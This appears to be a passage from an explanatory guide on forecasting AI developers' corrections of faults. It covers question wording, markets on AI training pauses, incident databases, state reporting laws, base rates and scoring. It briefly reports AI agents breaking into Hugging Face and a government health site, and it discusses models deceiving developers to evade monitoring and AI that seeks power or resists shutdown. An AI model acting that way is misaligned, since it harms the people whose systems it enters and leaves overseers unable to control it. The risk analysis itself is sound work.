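> A major fault is a specific behaviour of a product that meets two conditions. Reuters or the Associated Press must first report it between January 1, 2027 and November 30, 2027 (UTC), and by November 30 the developer must publicly acknowledge it as a fault or a government body must order the developer to stop it. The first major fault is the first to meet both conditions. The 14 days run from the first news report or the order, whichever came earlier. If the fault appears in several of the developer's products, the developer must correct it in all of them. The correction must still be in place at the end of day 14.

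| Case | Draft | Repaired question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, within five days |
| Grok, January 2026 | Yes or No, depending on the product | No: the app still produced the images |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Undecided: Anthropic disputed the fault | Yes, on the same day |

The repaired question is still biased towards cases in which somebody has already started to respond, because it excludes any fault that the developer ignores and no government acts on. It also leaves out the OpenAI agent that opened Medicare files, because the public could not use that agent. Covering such agents would take a companion question. Juan Gil supports asking about several proxies in this way in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, though he sees a drawback in forecasters spreading their attention over more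 questions.

### Six ways a question goes wrong

Testing against past cases catches only the mistakes that those cases expose. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasting questions, lists six common faults, and each has a counterpart in questions about AI corrections.

A question is ambiguous when a key term has several meanings. In "Will an AI company recall a model?", for example, it is unclear whether "recall" covers OpenAI dropping GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025. *It's Not On The House* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes prediction markets that took about $57 million in trades on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the half-time show without a microphone, so the meaning of "perform" was open to dispute.

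A question is underspecified when its terms are clear but its criteria give no answer for something that could easily happen. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a published test shows that a fix works. One group tests in English and finds the fault gone, while another tests in Hindi and finds no change. Parallel Forecast gives a similar example, in which a journal article shows that speech recognition software beats people in some domains and loses in most others.

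Spurious resolution happens when an event meets a question's wording but has nothing to do with its purpose. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question about deaths in the South China Sea, meant to track political conflict, that resolves Yes because a battleship accidentally runs over a fishing boat. Similarly, "Will a court force an AI developer to withdraw a product?" could resolve Yes over a trademark dispute. The model question guards against this by requiring that the developer act because of the fault.

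A trivial pathway is subtler, because the event is the right one but its outcome depends mostly on something uninteresting. For example, the number of rollbacks that OpenAI announces in 2027 will depend heavily on how often it releases updates and how willing it is to talk about rollbacks. A forecaster could do well on that question by studying the company's communications policy, without learning anything about its ability to reverse a mistake.

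A threshold set too low or too high leaves almost nothing to forecast. At least one leading developer will almost certainly patch something in 2027, and almost certainly none will withdraw every model it sells. Extreme thresholds can also make the answer depend on unusual cases. Parallel Forecast compares the date when AI can do 100% of jobs with the date when it can do 99.999%. These dates may be far apart because of a few odd occupations. If the model question required a correction to reach every user, the answer might depend on a few people who never update their phones.

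The last fault on the list is distorted incentives. Parallel Forecast's example is a question on whether the world will end, since nobody can collect on a Yes. Forecasters may also try to change the event itself. Gil's example is a Polymarket question on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week. Someone went to his live stream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more. Similarly, someone with a large bet that a model will be withdrawn could look for a way around its safeguards and publish it or give it to a regulator. Metaculus asks writers to imagine stakes high enough to tempt somebody to interfere, and to avoid questions where the interference would be illegal or harmful. The risk is low for a small question played for points, but a market worth millions needs more protection, especially against company insiders.

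Gil adds that a question can be clear and well aimed and still fail because nobody wants to answer it. Fine print discourages people from answering, which is why Metaculus suggests keeping the headline and main criteria short and putting the details below them.

### A live market on AI pauses

Several platforms have run questions about AI companies stopping or withdrawing something. The most instructive is on Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused "development or training on any model", or "any other AI research", for safety reasons. The version with a deadline of 1 January 2027 opened in December 2024, and ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) lists its price at 10% on 3 June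 2026.

Read literally, the contract covers almost any pause. It sets no minimum size or length, so a lab that stopped one small experiment for an afternoon would trigger payment. It also doesn't define "safety reasons", so closing a robotics workshop after an injury might count. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* quotes a trader who called the question "so weird" because companies routinely pause development over safety concerns. If that is right, traders reading the contract literally should have priced it close to 100%. The 10% price probably reflected their guesses about how strictly Kalshi's staff would read the rule, at least as much as their views on the companies.

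The sources also conflict, since Kalshi's full terms name the four companies and The New York Times, while the summary on the market page names only the newspaper. A company could therefore satisfy the terms by announcing a pause on its own site while a trader who had read only the summary was still waiting for an article. Longterm Wiki concludes that this is effectively a market on whether the newspaper will publish a certain kind of story, which is a trivial pathway.

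The rule ought to easily handle an event from August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold after that, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Four wordings give different answers for this event. The comparison ignores the Metaculus question's deadline, which had already passed.

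| Question | What counts as a pause | OpenAI's August pause |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, before 2027 | One of four labs pauses training on any model, or any AI research, for safety reasons | Yes, on the literal wording |
| Metaculus, before 2026 | A lab announces a pause on all training runs above a certain size, of any length, citing safety | Arguable: the largest runs stopped, but OpenAI described one kind of training |
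| Manifold, before 2027 | A company takes a concrete step and gives safety as its primary reason | Probably yes |
| Manifold, list for 2026 | Frontier companies agree on a pause of at least a month | No |

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* showed a community forecast of 5% in October 2024. It avoids Kalshi's main problem by requiring a pause on *all* runs above a size limit, but it lets the company choose the limit. Manifold, a platform that uses play money, copied the question and its criteria in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. Specifying a narrow cause for the pause can make a question easy to settle. The question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) on whether labs would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google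 DeepMind within two weeks of the deadline.

A better Kalshi rule would pay out only if a named company said it had paused all training above a stated amount of computing power for at least 30 days because of something a model did or could do. Outsiders would still depend on the company's word, since they cannot see its training runs.

These differences matter when someone quotes a market price without its resolution rule. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that a halt of any length would hit the chip supply chain. If Polymarket's rule resembled Kalshi's, the market would have paid out on a pause like OpenAI's while most of the chips kept running.

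Questions about withdrawals are rarer. In early July 2026, Polymarket traders put a 31% chance on the US government removing public access to another Anthropic model that year, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* covers similar action against OpenAI, but unlike Kalshi's question, its definition "will not be particularly legalistic". The author describes what happened to Anthropic and says the question will resolve Yes if something comparable happens to OpenAI. A withdrawal counts if a large fraction of the people who had access lose it, so suspending access only for non-Americans would be enough. The known case makes the rule much easier to understand than Kalshi's, but the rest depends on the author's judgment of what is comparable.

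### Tight rules or a trusted judge

The Kalshi and Manifold questions fall on opposite sides of a long-running dispute over whether writers should settle everything in the text beforehand or let a trusted person or group decide cases the text doesn't cover, based on the question's purpose. Metaculus calls such a judge a resolution council.

Metaculus mostly favours resolving questions by the text of their criteria. It compares the criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters agree to a scoring method when they take part. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts will mean little. Gil adds that people who expect a judge to decide must forecast the judge's decision as well as the event itself. This puts off cautious forecasters and those who care about the subject. A judge with a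 hidden stake could also rule in their own favour, though in 2021 he did not think this was a big problem.

A question writer has to choose between the date of the event and the date of the news, because a ruling made after trading has started can be costly. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes one such ruling. On 1 June 2026, the company Strategy disclosed that it had sold bitcoin the week before. Trading was still open on whether it would sell any by 31 May, so Hunter Guo bought thousands of contracts that he expected to pay out. Polymarket then issued a note saying that the news had to be out by 11:59pm on 31 May, and Guo lost $35,000. The same confusion could easily arise with AI faults, which often come to light late, as the Medicare breach did. The model question makes this choice by starting its clock with the first report or order.

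Tight rules can also produce absurd results. The betting exchange Tradesports ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. North Korea did, but Tradesports settled the contract as No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to comment on matters it considered secret. Gil does not think the contract's writers were obviously wrong to require this, since the department normally confirms such launches. A question on government-ordered AI withdrawals could fail in the same way if it relied on an agency that keeps its orders confidential.

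The argument for a council is that nobody can foresee every outcome, especially over long time horizons. For example, an outlet may close, or a company may stop using the word "model". Gil concedes that some ambiguity can help if strict wording seems likely to miss what the asker cares about and forecasters trust the judge. Metaculus uses councils only for questions it thinks could be in the platform's top 1% by impact, and may replace a member who becomes unavailable.

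Questions about AI corrections should be resolved mainly by tight rules, because people's general views of AI risk would colour their verdict on whether a company really fixed something. The platform should follow clear wording even when the result looks silly. Where the wording is unclear, the council should follow the question's stated purpose. The model question limits its council to two facts that documents may leave open: whether a correction reached half of the users and whether it reduced the fault enough. It also disqualifies anyone with a stake in a listed developer. Platforms could check the wording with little effort by asking a second question, on how likely the first is to resolve as ambiguous, as Gil suggests. Gil notes that Augur, a decentralised prediction market, let people buy contracts that paid out if a question proved invalid, so others could take a high price as a warning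 about the wording.

### Writing and settling questions with language models

Good questions take time to write and resolve, and a record of AI corrections could need dozens a year. Metaculus generally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tried to have language models do both tasks. They work at FutureSearch, which built the system.

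Their system started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles plus a revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 rough questions about the last months of 2025, and other agents added precise criteria. Separate agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could later settle it. The system kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled each question, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions.

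To check the results, an expert forecaster settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. The expert found that three should have been annulled and that the system had settled four wrongly, two with the opposite answer and two by answering questions it should have annulled. From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions should have been annulled and 4.9% were settled wrongly. These estimates are slightly higher than the raw rates because the calculation initially assumes that every rate is equally likely, which amounts to adding one question with the problem and one without it to the sample: (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%.

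The evidence that the system has an advantage over Metaculus in annulment rate is weak. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and the paper presents the system's lower rate as a strong result. However, the plausible range for the system's rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus's rate. The system's questions also closed within about three months, whereas many on Metaculus stay open for years, leaving far more time for problems to arise. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the system's questions, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

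The errors are more worrying for AI corrections than the average suggests. The system had most trouble establishing that something little-reported had *not* happened, and finding answers in databases that had to be searched through a form. A company that quietly restores an older version, or never makes a promised repair, presents the same difficulty. Gemini also tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source, and on its own it would not have annulled any questions. In the Grok case, it might well have accepted X's announcement as proof of a fix. Newer models may do better, but a model could also end up ruling on whether its own developer had corrected a fault, and that conflict of interest would need to be managed.

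Language models are already useful for drafting questions and for finding flaws in them, for instance by searching for events that would meet a question's wording but miss its purpose. When questions about corrections are resolved, a person should check every No based on an absence of news and every Yes based only on the company's word.

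## From incident records to probabilities and scores

Once a question has clear criteria, a forecaster needs a starting probability. This usually comes from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened per unit of time or per opportunity. The established public records list AI incidents rather than corrections, so forecasters have to search them for cases that meet the definition of a correction event.

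### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects cases in which deployed AI caused harm or nearly did. Its editors check each submission by hand. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counts 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The report describes the records as reliable but cautions that they lean towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

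Most entries have nothing to do with correction. One from November 2026 concerns a doctored video of a Slovenian surgeon endorsing a fake parasite remedy, and no developer had a faulty system to roll back. Another concerns a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial. The city suspended the service, so this is probably a correction event, but a forecaster interested only in chatbots would have to leave it out.

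The database has been growing faster. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Atherton (2026) counts 108 for the following three months, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 has 148. By 16 November 2026, the numbering had reached 1828, up 210 in three and a half months.

Atherton warns against treating these batches as a measure of how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what he and his colleagues chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because he searched back through local news there after an election. Another concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. A trend fitted to the batches would therefore partly reflect the editors' workload. It is better to sort entries by incident date and leave out the last few months, which the editors are still filling in.

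The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, tracks a broader set of events. Software for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* scans news in many languages for incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. The combined total of incidents and hazards rose from about 17,991, when the newest entry was dated 29 September 2026, to about 18,935, when it was dated 10 November, an increase of about 22 a day.

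The software applies its labels loosely. It classed Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard. It also counted it as an incident when Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, although he got them back. The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the growing total partly reflects growing news coverage of AI. The monitor is useful for finding cases that English-speaking editors missed, but coders should check every case.

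A third list, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into new categories (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Because both lists draw on the same entries, a trend that appears in both is not independently confirmed.

### Reports that the law requires

Journalists and lawsuits bring most incidents to light, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps. California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

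- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

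Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's undressed images clearly qualifies. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents would count only if they met the deception condition. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials in September to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like these. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations of 18 November, which include wider incident reporting and state power to order emergency shutdowns.

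SB 53 also has a drawback for anyone studying corrections, because it doesn't require developers to report whether they fixed anything. An incident report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The deadlines below come from the bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

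The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, takes effect in December 2027.

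| Record | Deadline for reporting | What the public can see | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | None | Every entry | Number 1828, mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | None | Every entry | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, November 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | None yet |
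| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2028 | None: law starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No public list | None |

California takes reports from developers and the public through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes. Both states exempt the reports themselves from public-records requests, so for now forecasters have to build their base rates from news and company statements. California's first summary will give them a total to compare with the public record, but no company names.

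### Turning a count into a probability

Suppose a coder searches the records and finds six correction events in the past 18 months, which is a rate of four a year. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in a future period is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

The formula comes from working out the chance that nothing happens. If we divide the period into *n* short slices, each has a chance of about (rate × time)/*n* of containing an event, so the chance that all are empty is (1 − (rate × time)/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rate × time). For the next three months, rate × time is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the chance of at least one event is P = 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%.

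Six events is a small sample, so the true rate is uncertain. The usual 95% interval for a count of six runs from about 2.2 to 13.1, which gives a three-month probability between 31% and 89%. A forecaster should therefore be willing to adjust the 63% estimate substantially in light of other evidence. The rate will also come out too high if the coder starts counting on the day of a famous rollback, because that window was chosen to contain an event.

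When the record contains no events, the formula gives a probability of zero, which is far too confident. A simple remedy is to treat all rates as equally likely before looking at the record. After a time *T* without an event, the chance of at least one in the next period *t* is then *t*/(*T* + *t*). For example, after eighteen months without an event, the chance of at least one in the next three months is 3/21, or about 14%.

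The model question about fixing the first major fault of 2027 needs a proportion instead of a rate. With the repaired wording, the question would have resolved Yes for GPT-4o, No for Grok and Yes for Claude Fable 5. Adding one imaginary Yes and one imaginary No, as Bosse and colleagues did for their error rates, gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%. This is only a rough starting estimate, because the cases were chosen to test the wording, not sampled at random.

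### When a constant rate fails

The rate of corrections may grow as the number of AI products and users grows. If it doubles every year, six events over the past 18 months imply a current rate of about 6.4 a year, and the probability of at least one correction in the next three months is 83%, compared with 63% at a constant rate. Calculating the risk per model release instead of per month can help. Six corrections in 60 releases is 10% per release, so if developers plan ten releases next quarter, the chance of at least one correction is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This works only if the risk per release stays the same, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

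Events also come in clusters, because once one company admits that its agents broke out of a test, others check their own logs and regulators ask questions. If corrections typically arrive in pairs, four a year form only two clusters, and the probability of at least one correction in three months falls to 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%.

A change in reporting rules can make past incident counts a poor guide to future ones. If California adopts a wider definition of a reportable incident, its count will jump even if AI behaves no differently. The OECD lists a report that Australia plans an AI regulator with rapid incident reporting, after the OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website. Forecasters should expect a new duty to report to reveal cases that would previously have stayed hidden. Once there is enough data, they should estimate the incident rate from the period after the duty begins.

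No version of the formula can supply a base rate for the first critical try, since by definition nobody has a record of one.

### Why a flat count can hide a worse record

Even a perfect count of corrections would be hard to interpret, because several things affect it at once:

published corrections = failures × share detected × share reversed × share made public

Here the share reversed is the share of detected failures that people correct. Suppose that in one year AI systems fail ten times. People detect half of the failures, correct 80% of those, and make half of the corrections public, so the public count is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2. The next year there are twenty failures and people correct only 40% of those they detect. The public count is again 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, although the share reversed has halved.

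The count can also mislead in the other direction. If companies become more open and publish twice the share of their corrections, the count doubles even if nothing else changes. People with opposite views on whether mistakes are becoming less fixable could cite the same figures.

### Estimating the factors separately

The share reversed is the easiest to estimate, provided the record includes faults that nobody fixed. In the first year of the example, people detect five faults, fix four and leave one. If half of each group becomes public, outsiders see two fixed faults and, on average, half an unfixed one, so 80% of the faults they see are fixed. In the second year they see two fixed and three unfixed, or 40%. These percentages match the true shares, even though the number of public fixes is two in both years. The estimate is accurate only if companies publish unfixed faults as readily as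 fixed ones. That is unlikely, so the estimate will usually be too high. Cases that journalists and outside testers found are a useful check.

Developers can measure the share of faults they detect by planting known faults in a system and counting how many their monitoring catches. They can also compare two separate searches, as biologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose the developer's staff find 30 faults, an outside team finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The staff found 12 of the outside team's 20, so they probably catch about 60% of all faults, and the total is about 30/0.6 = 50. If both teams tend to find the same obvious faults, the real total is higher. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor will therefore not reveal how many failures there are, because both depend heavily on news reports and are likely to miss faults that never reached a journalist.

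Estimating the share of incidents that become public requires a confidential source. When California publishes its first summary, analysts can compare the number of critical incidents with the number that had already appeared in the press. The comparison will cover only very serious incidents, and nobody will be able to match individual cases because the summary will be anonymous. Surveys cover less serious incidents. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database grew by 55%. This suggests that some of the database's growth came from better coverage. But among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, so the survey results are also consistent with a real increase.

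Nobody can count failures directly. Analysts can estimate the number by dividing the published count by their estimates of the other three factors, but the errors multiply. If each share could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of more than three. The share reversed is therefore a better subject for forecasting questions than the number of failures.

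### Scoring a forecast

When a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The squared penalty used earlier is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect to score best on average when they report the probabilities they believe.

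Take the forecaster who says 63%. The table compares that forecast with a coin-flip guess and two very confident ones.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log score if it happens | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.137 | 0.397 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

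The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If something happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%, the Brier score gives them nearly the same penalty, while the logarithmic score gives the second forecaster a penalty 50% larger. The logarithmic score therefore suits questions about severe AI faults better, because the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters there. But under it a single wrong forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty, so platforms usually limit the probabilities that people can enter.

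A single result is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true probability is 63%, a forecaster who answers 63% has an expected Brier score of 0.233, compared with 0.250 for one who always answers 50%. That difference is small compared with the variation due to luck on each question, so it would take about 220 independent questions of this kind to establish it with reasonable confidence. Accumulating that many questions on AI corrections will take a long time, so their scores should be pooled with those from related questions.

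### How well forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters have a poor record on AI capabilities, mostly because they expected too little. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, and their logarithmic scores were 3.8 and 2.5, all much worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

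An error on one question could be bad luck, but in 2026 the institute found the same pattern in its newer expert panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts with distant dates cannot be checked quickly. In June 2026, the institute's median expert forecast that AGI would arrive in 2050 and its median superforecaster forecast 2047, both assuming it arrives this century.

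These errors are related, because faster progress than people expected can push many answers the same way. Ten AI questions that all resolve above the forecast are therefore much weaker evidence of bad judgment than ten unrelated misses, but they are still a good reason to adjust. A forecaster who uses a constant rate of AI failures is implicitly assuming that systems will not become much more capable or more widely used, which seems too cautious given the record.

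The record is less informative about corrections. Whether a company withdraws a model depends on its managers, its customers and the authorities, and someone who underestimated a maths result might still judge those people well. A sensible forecaster would therefore use the institute's results to raise the expected number of failures, but keep the expected share reversed close to the share in the case record until enough questions about corrections have resolved.

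## Choosing questions whose answers carry information

Forecasters could resolve the model question about the first major fault of 2027 fairly easily and still learn almost nothing about second chances, because a quick repair that year would fit the pessimists' view as well as the optimists'. To judge whether a question is worth asking, a forecaster can estimate how much each possible answer would change the forecast they care about.

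### Conditional forecasts and the value of information

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another event does or does not happen. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that, before 2100, humanity suffers an AI failure it never recovers from. Nobody could score that forecast, since no platform would be left to resolve the question as Yes. She can instead consider an earlier event, such as a developer trying to shut down one of its own AI agents by the end of 2030 and failing for at least 30 days. She thinks this is 20% likely. If it happens, she will raise her forecast of an unrecoverable failure to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%.

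These numbers have to average to her starting forecast, or prior:

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 6% + 4% = 10%

If she had answered 60% instead of 30%, the first part alone would come to 12%, which is more than her prior, so she would have to change at least one of her numbers.

The value of information is the amount by which she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

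H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit for a 50% forecast and falls to zero as a forecast approaches 0% or 100%. Maya's prior has an entropy of 0.469 bits. If the shutdown fails, her entropy rises to 0.881, because 30% is closer to an even chance than 10% is. If there is no such failure, it falls to 0.286. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

0.469 − (0.20 × 0.881 + 0.80 × 0.286) ≈ 0.064 bits

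She should also expect her logarithmic score on the distant question to improve by this amount once she knows the answer. No question could give her more than 0.469 bits, so this one gives about 14% of the maximum.

For the model question, she thinks the developer has a 60% chance of fixing the fault in time. A fix would lower her forecast to 9% and a failure would raise it to 11.5%, which again averages to 10%. The question's value is only 0.0012 bits, over 50 times less. A question about a more dramatic event is little better if the event is very unlikely.

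| Near event | Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Value in bits | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer cannot shut down its own agent for 30 days | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.064 | 14% |
| Developer fixes the first major fault of 2027 in time | 60% | 9% | 11.5% | 0.0012 | 0.3% |
| AI agents seize a national power grid for a month | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.0025 | 0.5% |

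These numbers are all Maya's opinions. Someone who already thinks shutdown failures are routine, or that they have no bearing on catastrophe, would get a different ranking.

### The conditional-trees study of AI risk

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, who work at or with the Forecasting Research Institute, used this measure to look for good questions about AI risk. Their project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Their distant question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

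The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for a probability of extinction, and then for events by 2030 that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability the most. The interviewee chose the best event, updated their forecast assuming it happened, and then did the same for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a diagram of events with the forecast that would follow each one. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose ideas led to one of the most valuable questions. Staff then wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews.

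To narrow these down, eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, and five colleagues of the researchers stood in for worried experts. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question, while eleven experts answered smaller random sets. The average initial extinction forecast was 0.25% among superforecasters and 17% among experts, so the researchers divided each person's value of information by the maximum possible for that person and averaged the results within each group.

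| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
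| By 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an expensive AI that has sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, experts find alignment very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters' top question is largely about correctability, since it depends on whether people learn from a disaster. The question about a power-seeking AI is harder to interpret because it resolves Yes when developers have to attempt a shutdown, whether or not they succeed. A successful shutdown could count as a correction event, yet a Yes would multiply the superforecasters' extinction forecasts by 2.4 on average and the experts' by 1.4. The increase makes sense because the event would reveal a dangerous fault as well as a response to it. A forecaster interested in second chances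 should ask separately whether an AI seeks power in this way and, if so, whether the first shutdown attempt works.

Experts learned most from questions about alignment, while superforecasters preferred questions about visible harm. On average, superforecasters would be slightly less worried if no aligned, capable AI existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they may have taken this as a sign that no AI that powerful existed at all. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* warns that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and that a shared list of questions may not capture those differences. It suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities.

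The rankings are fragile, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster produced most of the score for the question about people losing access to bank accounts and voting. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Their score was 25% of their maximum, and without them the group's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. The question on deep learning revenue came third in the final ranking, but every superforecaster who rated it in the quick round had scored it zero.

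The researchers also compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The comparison probably favors the interview questions, because the superforecasters who rated the questions had already helped select the interview questions for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions for popularity. The results are good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but weaker evidence that expert interviews are the best way to find good questions.

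Several questions together can move a forecast further than one. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average extinction forecast had by then risen to 0.94%, mostly because one person had moved from 1% to 4.2%. They would multiply that average by 10.7 if all four bad events happened and by 0.3 if none did. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the chance of extinction if each event happens and if it doesn't. Those conditional forecasts still won't settle until 2100.

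### Thresholds change how much a question tells us

Maya's numbers describe how she expects to react, and people may react differently when the event happens. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured real reactions using Polymarket prices. It gave eight language models 293 questions from the site, with up to ten news articles on each, and had every model write a related question that would be settled within a given 30-day window. Another model found the answers and their dates. *CruxBench* then compared the original question's average price in the 24 hours before and after each answer.

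Each question resolves only one way, so nobody can see how far the price would have moved if the question had resolved the other way. But the average movement over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the value of information, provided that prices reflect beliefs and the answers caused the movements.

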